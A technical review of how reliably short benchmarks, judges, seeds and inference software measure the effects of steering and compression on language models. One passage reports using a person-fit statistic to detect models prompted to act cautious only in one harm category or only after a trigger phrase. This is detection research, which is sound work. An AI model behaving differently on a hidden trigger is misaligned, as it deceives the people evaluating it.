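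### Newer, stronger and specialized models

Even perfect item parameters describe only how the calibration models behave. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their method remained accurate for the newest models on the leaderboard. They also tested it on 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology and finance, which might do unusually well in some MMLU subjects and badly in others. For these specialized models, anchors chosen by grouping items that the same calibration models passed became clearly less accurate, while anchors chosen with IRT were only slightly affected.

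The result for IRT anchors is some of the best evidence that an IRT-based test can remain accurate after fine-tuning. But it covers the error in each model's score, not the error in the measured change from fine-tuning. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and after a rapid increase in capabilities. They recommend periodically updating the items and parameters with data from newer models.

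Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a full score on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one experiment, they calibrated on a random three-quarters of the models and tested on the rest. In the other, they calibrated on the worst half and tested on the best 30%, so every test model was better than every calibration model. The table gives average errors in points for some of the methods.

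| Method | Random split, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Weighted anchors | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the test models resembled the calibration models, a regression fitted to random items beat both IRT methods, which suggests that selecting items carefully matters less than learning to predict the full score from the answers. The same regression predicted the scores of stronger models badly. The IRT methods lost much less accuracy on those models, but they no longer beat a plain average. With 200 items, p-IRT was one point worse than the plain average, as expected from a biased method.

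Zhang and colleagues also state that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. But on average in the random split, their best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 items, compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. With 50 items, gp-IRT only matched the random sample of 100.

The experiments with newer models and with stronger models tested different things, so their differing results don't necessarily conflict. A new model on the leaderboard in early 2024 was not necessarily better than all the older ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues left a performance gap between the calibration models and the stronger models they tested. An alignment intervention can create the same gap on a single benchmark. If a truthfulness method works better than anything before it, the steered model will score above every calibration model on TruthfulQA, even if its general capability is ordinary.

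AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only calibrated method that beat the plain average overall when the test models were stronger. It draws items at random, predicts the model's result on every item in the benchmark, and then corrects the predictions:

AIPW estimate = average prediction on all N items + average error of the predictions on the items asked

In the earlier worked example, steering raised the full score by 5 points, but gp-IRT reported a rise of 3.1. The correction would recover the full 5 points. The predicted answers rose by only 1.5 points, while the actual answers on a random sample with the same mix of items would rise by 5. The predictions would therefore fall short by 3.5 points, and adding this to the predicted 1.5 gives 5. The sample must be random because prediction errors on selected anchors may not represent the errors on other items.

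AIPW has less chance error when its predictions are good, and is about as noisy as a random sample when they are poor. On stronger models, the gain over a plain average was about 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. For a steered model, the unsteered version might be a better predictor than any calibration model. If the unsteered model's answers on the full benchmark are used as the predictions, the AIPW estimate becomes that model's full score plus the paired difference on the sampled items.

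### The same questions in another language

Differential item functioning is a change in how models respond to particular items at the same overall ability. Researchers who study human exams look for it when they translate a test, because translation can make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being measured. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for it in AI benchmarks. They gave about 100 models the 250 mathematics problems of MGSM in 11 languages and 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in seven.

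After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. The average shift across all tested items was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of passing.

Discrimination transferred between languages much worse than difficulty did. Under the 2PL, the average correlation between two languages on MGSM was 0.48 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Within each language, separate groups of models gave similar parameters, so poor estimation does not seem to explain the disagreement. It seems an item can separate strong and weak models sharply in English without doing so in Swahili.

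Dhar and colleagues selected half the items of the multilingual MMLU in one language and used them to rank new language models in another. The median rank correlation was 0.88 when the items were selected with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with a three-parameter model. On MGSM all three gave about 0.95, so the simpler model is not always better.

These figures are for translation, which changes the items, so they do not carry over directly to steering, which changes the model. They do show that a change can affect which items are hard and which are informative even when it leaves the content of the questions the same. Running the same analysis on steering would require more than one steered model, because a single model would give only one answer per item.

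### Changing answers without changing ability

IRT describes any difference between two versions of a model as movement along one or a few ability scales, but steering may change a model in ways those scales don't capture. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when it steered for honesty but largely preserved capability when it steered for compassion. The method adjusts activations that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and neutral text happened to fall on the wrong side of the honesty boundary. The damage therefore depended on where ordinary text lay relative to one vector, which can't be inferred from other models' answers.

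Compression can change which items a model passes without changing its score. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a finding that compression tends to affect examples on which the original model was already unsure, and reports the same pattern in its own data. Those examples may not be the items of medium difficulty for the calibration models.

A short test can show a change when the full score stays the same. In the worked example, half the items are sharp and half are blunt, and the unsteered model passes 60% of each. Suppose steering makes the model pass five more of the 50 blunt anchors and five fewer of the 50 sharp ones, with matching changes on the rest of the benchmark. The full score stays at 60%. But the sharp items count four times as much in the ability estimate, so estimated ability falls by about 0.15, and p-IRT reports a loss of about four points. *Position* (2025), a paper on what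 evaluations should mean by "capability", points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different IRT abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. Researchers who want to measure ability can report this difference, but it would be a mistake to report it as a change in the benchmark score.

A large change can also cancel out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single safety factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight benchmarks, while the three factors described earlier (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77%. They are confident that there are at least two factors and less sure of the third. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so a single "safety ability" would combine quite different kinds of behaviour.

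Models that are stricter about refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which is the trade-off mentioned in the previous section. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard correlated negatively with ability on HarmBench and on SORRY-Bench, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77.

A good safety intervention would break this pattern. If steering makes a model refuse five more harmful requests and answer five more harmless ones, the first change pushes its estimated refusal strictness up and the second pushes it down. The changes cancel out if all ten items distinguish strict models from lenient ones equally well. The estimate would also stay the same if the model instead answered five more harmful requests and refused five more harmless ones. Separate scores for harmful and harmless requests would distinguish the improvement from the decline.

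Models of similar ability can also behave quite differently. The 41 pairs that 40-item tests could not separate gave different results on a median of 1,052 items. Some of that difference is noise. If the 2.8% self-disagreement on Do-Not-Answer held for every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a model compared with itself would differ on about 320 items, which would explain perhaps a third of the 1,052. The closest pair among all the models differed on 284 items, about what one would expect if both names referred to the same model.

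The remaining differences could matter a lot or very little, depending on the requests. If a team steers a model and finds no change in its ability, the model's behaviour may still have changed.

### Checking whether the answers fit

IRT offers a partial safeguard, called a person-fit statistic. It measures how surprising a model's answers are, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a common version:

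l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

L is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed answers. A strongly negative l_z means the tested model failed items that should have been easy for it, or passed items that should have been hard. They flagged any tested model with an l_z below −0.87, a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models.

They applied this check to the HarmBench runs described earlier, in which a prompt told models to be especially cautious. The check flagged 90% of runs where the caution applied only to one category of harm and 97% of runs where it applied only after a trigger phrase. When the caution applied to every request, the check flagged 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks much like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one caught most of these.

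This check is useful for steering studies and easy to run, since it needs only the item parameters and the answers that the team already has. But it can miss changes that are large enough to matter. In the worked example with a five-point gain on blunt items, the steered model's l_z would be about +0.6, well within the normal range, because each item had roughly a 60% chance of a pass and so neither result was very surprising. Person-fit works best when the intervention changes answers to items that are very easy or very hard under the fitted model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also caution that they tested prompted models, which may be easier to detect than models whose training has changed their behaviour.

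### Little evidence on steered models

No published study appears to have validated calibrated short tests on steered models by comparing the estimated effects of steering with the effects on full benchmarks. Researchers use the tests on steered models anyway. For example, *Angular Steering* (2025) steers a model by rotating its activations within a plane, and checks for side effects by running the whole tinyBenchmarks suite at every 10 degrees around the circle. The paper reports that accuracy was largely preserved and that in many cases the steered model beat the unsteered one. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, did noticeably worse between 160 and 280 degrees.

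The short tests were evidently sensitive enough to detect that drop. The reassuring results are harder to interpret, because tinyBenchmarks was calibrated on ordinary leaderboard models and gp-IRT can shrink a real loss. The many scores above the baseline are also weak evidence of improvement. Every angle is compared with the same unsteered score, so if that estimate came out low by chance, many angles would appear to beat it.

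*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study of compressed models, comes closer to the validation that steering needs. The researchers ran three models under seven conditions, including compression, smaller benchmarks and combinations of these, and compared the results with full-benchmark runs of the uncompressed models. They measured bias, reasoning quality and subgroup results as well as overall accuracy. Compression to 4 bits changed the results more than compression to 8 bits, and the changes varied with the model and the context. They conclude that a reduced evaluation should be checked against each conclusion researchers want to draw from it.

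Some teams could do this for steering without running any model again. MetaSteer, for example, tested steered models on the full MMLU and TruthfulQA. A team that has kept the individual answers from such tests can use gp-IRT to estimate the steered and unsteered models' scores from the 100 anchor items alone, then compare the estimated difference with the difference on the full benchmark. Repeating this for several steering vectors and strengths would show whether the short test understates, exaggerates or reverses the effects, and by how much.

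## Noise from answer sampling, random seeds, judges and servers

A steered model's score can change between runs even on the full benchmark. Language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, so a model may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. The score can also change if researchers rebuild the steering vector, use a different language model to grade the answers, or run the same model on different software.

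### Data noise and prediction noise

Let x be the probability that the model passes a given item, and let p be the average of x across items. If p is 60%, x might be 60% for every item. The choice of items would then make no difference, and the score would vary only because the model's sampled answers vary. Or the model might always pass 60% of the items and always fail the rest, in which case the score would depend only on which items are in the test. Most models fall in between.

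The data variance, D, is the variance of x across items. The prediction variance, P, is the average of x(1 − x), which is the variance of a single answer to a given item. The two always add up to p(1 − p), so the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), already includes both kinds of noise when the model answers each item once. If the model answers each of N items K times,

standard error = √((D + P/K) / N)

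Adding items reduces both kinds of noise, while repeating answers reduces only P. In Miller's example, the pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so D is 1/12 and P is 1/6. Answering each item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against counting K answers to one item as K separate items. The team should average the answers to each item, then calculate the standard error from the N averages.

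In a paired comparison, D is the variance across items of the gap between the two versions' pass probabilities. It is small if steering changes the pass probability by a similar amount on every item. P is the sum of the two versions' prediction variances, because each version samples its answers independently. Asking both versions the same questions therefore cancels much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise.

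The steering example had 10 gains and 5 losses on 100 items. The unsteered model might always pass 45 items, always fail 25 and have a 50% chance of passing each of the other 30. If steering raised that chance to two-thirds and changed nothing else, it would produce 10 gains and 5 losses on average. The table shows the standard errors for larger tests with the same mix of items.

| Items | Answers per item | Standard error of the unsteered score (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
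|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Asking 400 different items once each gives a clearly more precise estimate of the unsteered model's score than asking 100 items four times each. The two designs are almost equally precise for estimating the difference between the steered and unsteered scores. New items are never worse than the same number of repeated answers, but a team that has run out of items can get most of the benefit by repeating the ones it has.

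The same 10 gains and 5 losses could come from two versions that never change their answers. P would then be zero, and the standard error would stay at 3.8 points however often the team repeated the test. The team can't tell these cases apart with one answer per item, but two answers per item give a rough estimate of P, which is half the share of items on which the two results differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 25% disagreement on TruthfulQA and 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer. At those rates, comparing a model with itself on 100 items would give standard errors of 5 points and 1.7 points, respectively.

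### What Wang measured

Wang estimated prediction noise and data noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using recorded answers to many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about a thousand recorded answers from each model to each problem, the data standard error was typically less than half the prediction standard error.

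The gap can be even larger for closely related models. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. The data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error. With one answer per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

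Wang's figures for HumanEval show how averaging adds to the benefit of pairing, for two models that score around 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per task | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per task | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives the smallest observed difference that would reach significance. A true difference has to be about 40% larger than that to have an 80% chance of being detected, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row.

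Wang also proposes, as a rule of thumb for tests with one answer per item, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. Wang explains this by assuming that pass probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most items near 0% or 100%. Each model's prediction variance is then half of p(1 − p). If two models have the same pass probability on every item, there is no paired data noise, and their prediction variances add up to p(1 − p), the total variance of a single score.

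The rule is useful for reading papers that report only total scores. At a pass rate of 60%, it amounts to assuming that about 24% of items are discordant. It would somewhat overstate the noise in the steering example, where 15% are discordant, and understate it for an intervention that changes many answers in both directions.

All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect, such as mathematics and programming tests. Wang did not test whether the findings hold for safety scores. A model might refuse the same requests almost every time, which would leave little prediction noise to average away. Steering can also consistently help on some prompts and hurt on others, and this variation counts as data noise.

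### Why temperature zero hides the noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated tests on the same computer will then usually give the same score, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can triple the smallest variance achievable by averaging repeated answers. Suppose every item is a true-or-false question that the model answers in one token, with pass probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, every probability above 50% becomes a certain pass and every probability below 50% a certain fail. P, the variance from answer sampling, falls from 1/6 to zero, but D, the variance between items, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4 for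 a single answer per item, but averaging repeated answers no longer reduces it.

The average score can change too. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between one-third and 100%, the model passes 67% of items at its normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero. Wang found a similar tradeoff between the two kinds of noise on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

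This rounding can exaggerate or hide the effect of steering. If steering raises the chance of a truthful answer from 45% to 55% on each of a group of true-or-false items, the temperature-zero score on that group jumps from 0 to 100%. If it raises the chance from 55% to 65%, the score doesn't change.

Miller recommends not changing the temperature. When the model answers in a single token, the team can use the probability it gives to the correct answer as the item's score. This removes prediction noise without repeated sampling. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, so the team then has to collect several answers to each item.

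Madaan and colleagues also found less noise in probability-based scores. On ARC-Challenge, the average score was 46 times its standard deviation across training seeds when they counted correct answers, and 382 times when they used probabilities. That ratio is hard to interpret because a score that barely differed between models would also have a high one. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a more informative ratio, the largest gap between any two models divided by the variation between late training checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained 63% of the variation in how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two larger models would score higher.

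### Training runs with different seeds

Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, so the variation in the models' scores directly measures run noise. The table compares the standard deviation between these models with the ordinary standard error of one model's score, calculated from the intervals they report.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Standard error of one score (points) |
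|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

All ten models were evaluated on the same tests, so the seed column contains no data noise. On COPA, two models trained with the same recipe could easily differ by six points. These 2024 results are for models that scored close to chance on MMLU, so the exact values are mostly of historical interest.

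The last two rows show that a new seed can shift many answers in the same direction, and this should still hold. If a new seed changed each answer independently, the changes would largely cancel over thousands of items, and the standard deviation between seeds could not exceed the ordinary standard error. On BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, it does. Wang also distinguishes training seeds from the seeds used to sample answers. In Wang's data, pairs of models that differed only in training seed were significantly different more often than expected by chance on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and less often on HellaSwag.

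Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, compared results on individual items across training seeds in models with 410 million parameters. Items from HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied more than items from other benchmarks. Unstable items can still produce a stable average when there are 10,042 of them, which is why this finding is compatible with the low value for HellaSwag in the table. The average of a hundred-item version would be less stable. Haupt and colleagues know of only one public collection of models that has several training seeds and several checkpoints for each, which helps to explain why evidence on run noise is scarce.

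Training many models is expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial values and ten with different orderings of the training data. They then compared the variation between these models with the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure were usually noisy by the other, with an R² of 0.82 for initial values and 0.86 for data order. (An R² of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.)

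A team can therefore use late checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks. But the two kinds of variation can differ in size even when they are highly correlated. On ARC-Challenge, the final 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models covered a range of 1.7 points, or a standard deviation of about 0.4 points if the scores are normally distributed. Madaan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.8 points between seeds on the same benchmark, although with larger models.

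Both studies varied the seeds of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Alignment work more often involves fine-tuning, a shorter stage of further training, where run noise could be quite different in size but is unlikely to be zero. Dodge and colleagues found in 2020 that fine-tuning seeds could change the ranking of competing methods.

Building a steering vector often involves no random training. Averaging the activations from a fixed set of examples gives the same vector every time, so the relevant variation comes from which examples the team chooses and how it words them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from seven types of prompt for the same behaviours, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Low similarity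 between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that their scores will differ, and a team has to test several vectors to find out whether they do.

### Confidence intervals from three and five runs

Suppose a team builds three steering vectors from different random samples of examples, and they raise the truthfulness score by 3, 5 and 7 points. The average gain is 5 points and the standard deviation, s, is 2. With R runs, the 95% confidence interval is

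average ± t × s / √R

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. The value of t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

| Runs | Gains (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval using t | Interval using 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.15 | 0.0 to 10.0 | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| 5 | 3, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 0.89 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 3.2 to 6.8 |

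Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval. A team that used 1.96 as the multiplier would get intervals that contain the true average only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five, assuming that the gains follow a normal curve. This is because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. If the sample standard deviation s is 2 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 1 to 13 points with three runs, and from 1.2 to 5.7 with five.

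In a fine-tuning study, the comparison model may also need to be trained with several seeds. Five runs with the intervention and five without would give an interval of ±2.9 points around the difference if each group had a standard deviation of 2 points.

These intervals cover run noise, along with any prediction noise in the scores. They leave out data noise, because every run took the same test. For a claim about new questions as well, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

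√(S/R + D/N + P/(N × K × R))

where S is the variance between runs in the true gain, and D and P are the paired variances from before. This formula also shows why many answers from one run cannot replace several runs. Suppose S corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points, and the team uses the 100 items from the steering example. With one vector and ten answers per item, the standard error is 2.4 points. With a thousand answers per item it only falls to 2.1, because S is still divided by one. Five vectors with a single answer per item would be just as precise, and would need 500 answers from the steered model instead of 100,000.

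Item-level results are very useful for measuring prediction noise, since each item gives separate evidence about how much the answers vary. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five answers each, estimates of prediction variance had 500 times less variance when based on individual items than when based on the five total scores. That calculation assumes each answer varies independently, but a training seed can shift many answers together, so a hundred items from one run provide only one observation of the seed's effect.

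### Automated judges and prompt wording

A second language model often marks a model's free-form answers. These judges disagree with one another, and their verdicts can depend on the wording of their instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges marked 141 responses from four models, using five versions of the prompt.

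Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12.4%. Differences between items in the same hazard category contributed 20.8%. The wording itself, averaged over judges, contributed less than 0.5%. Three judges are too few to estimate how much judges vary in general, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn.

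Across the safety ratings and a separate political ideology task, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide. By Messing's projection, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost of the simplest design.

Adding items doesn't reduce the noise from using a single judge. Suppose judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a team uses one judge to score a model with a true pass rate of 60%. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval would contain the true rate about 91% of the time. With 2,000 items, the interval would be much narrower but still centred on one judge's scores, so it would contain the true rate only about half the time. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot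 Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. With one judge and one prompt, coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons.

If the same judge marks the steered and unsteered models and is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels out of the difference in their scores. But steering may change the style of the answers as well as their content. If a truthfulness vector makes a model hedge more, one judge may count the hedged answers as truthful and another as evasive, so the measured gain would depend on the judge. Messing's analysis doesn't cover interactions between the judge and the model it marks, so the 43.8% doesn't predict the error in a steering effect. A team can check for this by having several judges mark both models and comparing the gains.

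Random marking errors also make an effect harder to detect. Suppose a judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, independently for the two versions. The five-point gain shrinks to four points, and the share of discordant items rises from 15% to 28%. Reaching 80% power then takes about 1,350 items instead of 463.

Prompt wording is a smaller problem on some benchmarks. On MMLU, which needs no judge, Messing found average scores between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording, which Messing excluded, omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the model's output limit cut off many answers. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised prompts' share of the variance to 70%, so the conclusion depends heavily on which prompts seem reasonable to include.

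Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature. The benchmark has only 198 science questions, and the differences were not statistically significant. They could be noise or real effects that the test was too small to confirm.

### Inference software and hosting providers

An inference engine is the software that loads a model and generates its answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) ran five models on six engines, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same and the temperature at zero. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Hugging Face's Transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama. It scored within 0.3 points of the Transformers result on three other engines and 73.5% on the remaining one.

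Most of the largest gaps came from hidden settings. By default, Ollama penalizes a model for repeating words, which harms mathematical reasoning because it has to repeat numbers and terms. Removing the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing only that marker raised the score by 7.4 points.

Repeating the test would not have revealed any of this. Pape and colleagues used twelve seeds for every configuration, and on GSM8K each engine gave this model the same score all twelve times, even though the scores differed by 16.6 points between engines. The same model's vulnerability also varied by 8.9 points between engines on JailbreakBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get a model to comply with harmful requests.

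Smaller differences remain even after a team matches the settings. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number of prompts processed together and the number and type of GPUs could change a model's answers under greedy decoding. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps.

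*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested five software frameworks with three small models on six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. With greedy decoding and matched settings, the variance between frameworks was 39% of the variance with default settings. Part of the default variance was avoidable, because one framework stopped every answer after 16 tokens and another set no limit. In the worst configuration, changing the framework altered one Llama model's results on 40% of TruthfulQA items, but it never altered a Gemma model's results on more than 13% of the items in any benchmark.

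Many researchers send their questions to a hosting provider instead of running models themselves. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different providers. Eight models classified sentences from British political manifestos, labeling each sentence 100 times at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time. This is a strict standard, because a sentence with a 1% chance of a different label on each attempt would fail it 63% of the time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within a single provider, so staying with one provider would not have solved the problem. On the team's own hardware, the labels were perfectly reproducible.

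Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in its results for openly available models. Some of this variation came from providers cutting answers short, returning empty ones or rejecting requests because of rate limits. The analysis counted rejected requests as wrong answers. Failures like these could also explain a drop in a capability score after an intervention, which is a reason to check how many of the failed items contain a complete answer.

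In steering studies, a difference between inference engines can look like an effect of steering. Adding a vector to a model's activations requires access to its internal computations, so a team may run the steered model in Transformers but take the unsteered score from a faster engine or a published table. In Pape and colleagues' tests, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points higher on GSM8K in Transformers than in Ollama. Running the unsteered model through the same code, with the steering strength set to zero, avoids this confusion.

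## Multiple comparisons and selecting the best configuration

The calculations so far apply to a team that tests one steered model. A team usually tests many versions of an intervention and reports the one that scored best. That version's score is too high on average, even if the team measured every score carefully, because picking the highest score favours versions whose scores were raised by chance.

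### The best of twenty useless settings

A steering study can require thousands of comparisons. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tested 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32, for 15 behaviours and three models. Counting only the eight strengths that the paper lists individually, this gives 18 × 8 × 15 × 3 = 6,480 scores. Copying a setting from an earlier study to avoid this search is risky, because *SteeringSafety* (2025) found little agreement between steering methods on the best layer or strength. In one of its comparisons, five methods selected layers 11, 11, 15, 21 and 25 of the same model, but their validation scores were all within three points of each other, so chance may have decided some of the choices.

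If a team tests 20 settings that have no effect, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate.

The highest score is misleading even if the team runs no significance test. On 100 items, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If steering does nothing, the highest of 20 independent scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the team would report a gain of about 9 points.

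### When the settings share items

In a real search, all the settings usually answer the same items, so part of the data noise cancels, as in any paired comparison. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the highest of N equally good candidates whose errors are correlated:

expected excess = standard error × √(1 − r) × m

Here r is the correlation between the errors, and m is the expected highest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for N = 20). If each pair of the 20 settings differs on 15% of items, as the two versions in the running example do, r is about 0.7 and the expected excess falls to 5.1 points. The five-point gain in the example is therefore about what a team should expect from the best of 20 settings that bring no real improvement.

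| Settings tried | Chance of a false positive (independent tests) | Expected gain of the best, independent scores (points) | Expected gain of the best, same 100 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 12.5 | 6.9 |

Neighbouring layers may produce even more similar answers. If any two settings differed on only 5% of items, the expected gain from picking the best of 20 would be 3 points.

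Sharing items and an unsteered baseline also lowers the family-wise error rate, from 64% to about 42% under the 15% assumption. The expected number of false positives is still one, so when false positives occur, they tend to occur together. Several significant results at neighbouring settings are therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than they appear to be.

A smaller search reduces the expected gain from luck, but less than proportionally. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cut a search from 110 steered runs to 15 or 5 by ranking layers in advance, without using behaviour scores. With one way of building the vectors, the three top-ranked layers recovered all of the best layer's improvement in the median case. By the formula above, cutting 110 runs to 15 reduces the expected gain from luck only from 7.0 points to 4.8.

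The inflation is smaller when some candidates really are better than others. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on which 173 entries had attempted the same 500 tasks. If all the entries were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 4.9 points too high. To estimate the actual inflation, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random and measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled the average down to account for the full benchmark's larger size, which gave 0.9 points. Even that is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025. A steering team that keeps its item-level results could apply the same method to its own search.

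Choosing settings on the test items also distorts rankings less when it is done for every model. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and language classifiers and compared choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on all five benchmarks, but often by little compared with other sources of noise. The rankings barely changed as long as every model was tuned the same way.

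*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares sources of activations for steering vectors this way, reporting each source's best score over the same grid of layers and strengths. The average success rate ranged from 20% for the worst source to 48% for the best, a gap that selection is unlikely to explain. But an unsteered model has no layer or strength to choose, so comparing it with the best of 20 steered versions favors steering.

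### Why significant results from weak studies exaggerate

A significance threshold also selects for lucky results, even if a team tests only one setting. With 15 discordant items out of 100, a significant gain requires at least 12 gains and at most 3 losses, a difference of at least nine points. If the true effect is four points, every significant gain will be more than twice the true value.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M error, for "magnitude". They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. If the true effect equals one standard error, power is 17% and significant estimates average about 2.5 times the truth. A four-point effect on 100 items is close to this case, so significant estimates of it would average about ten points. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12.

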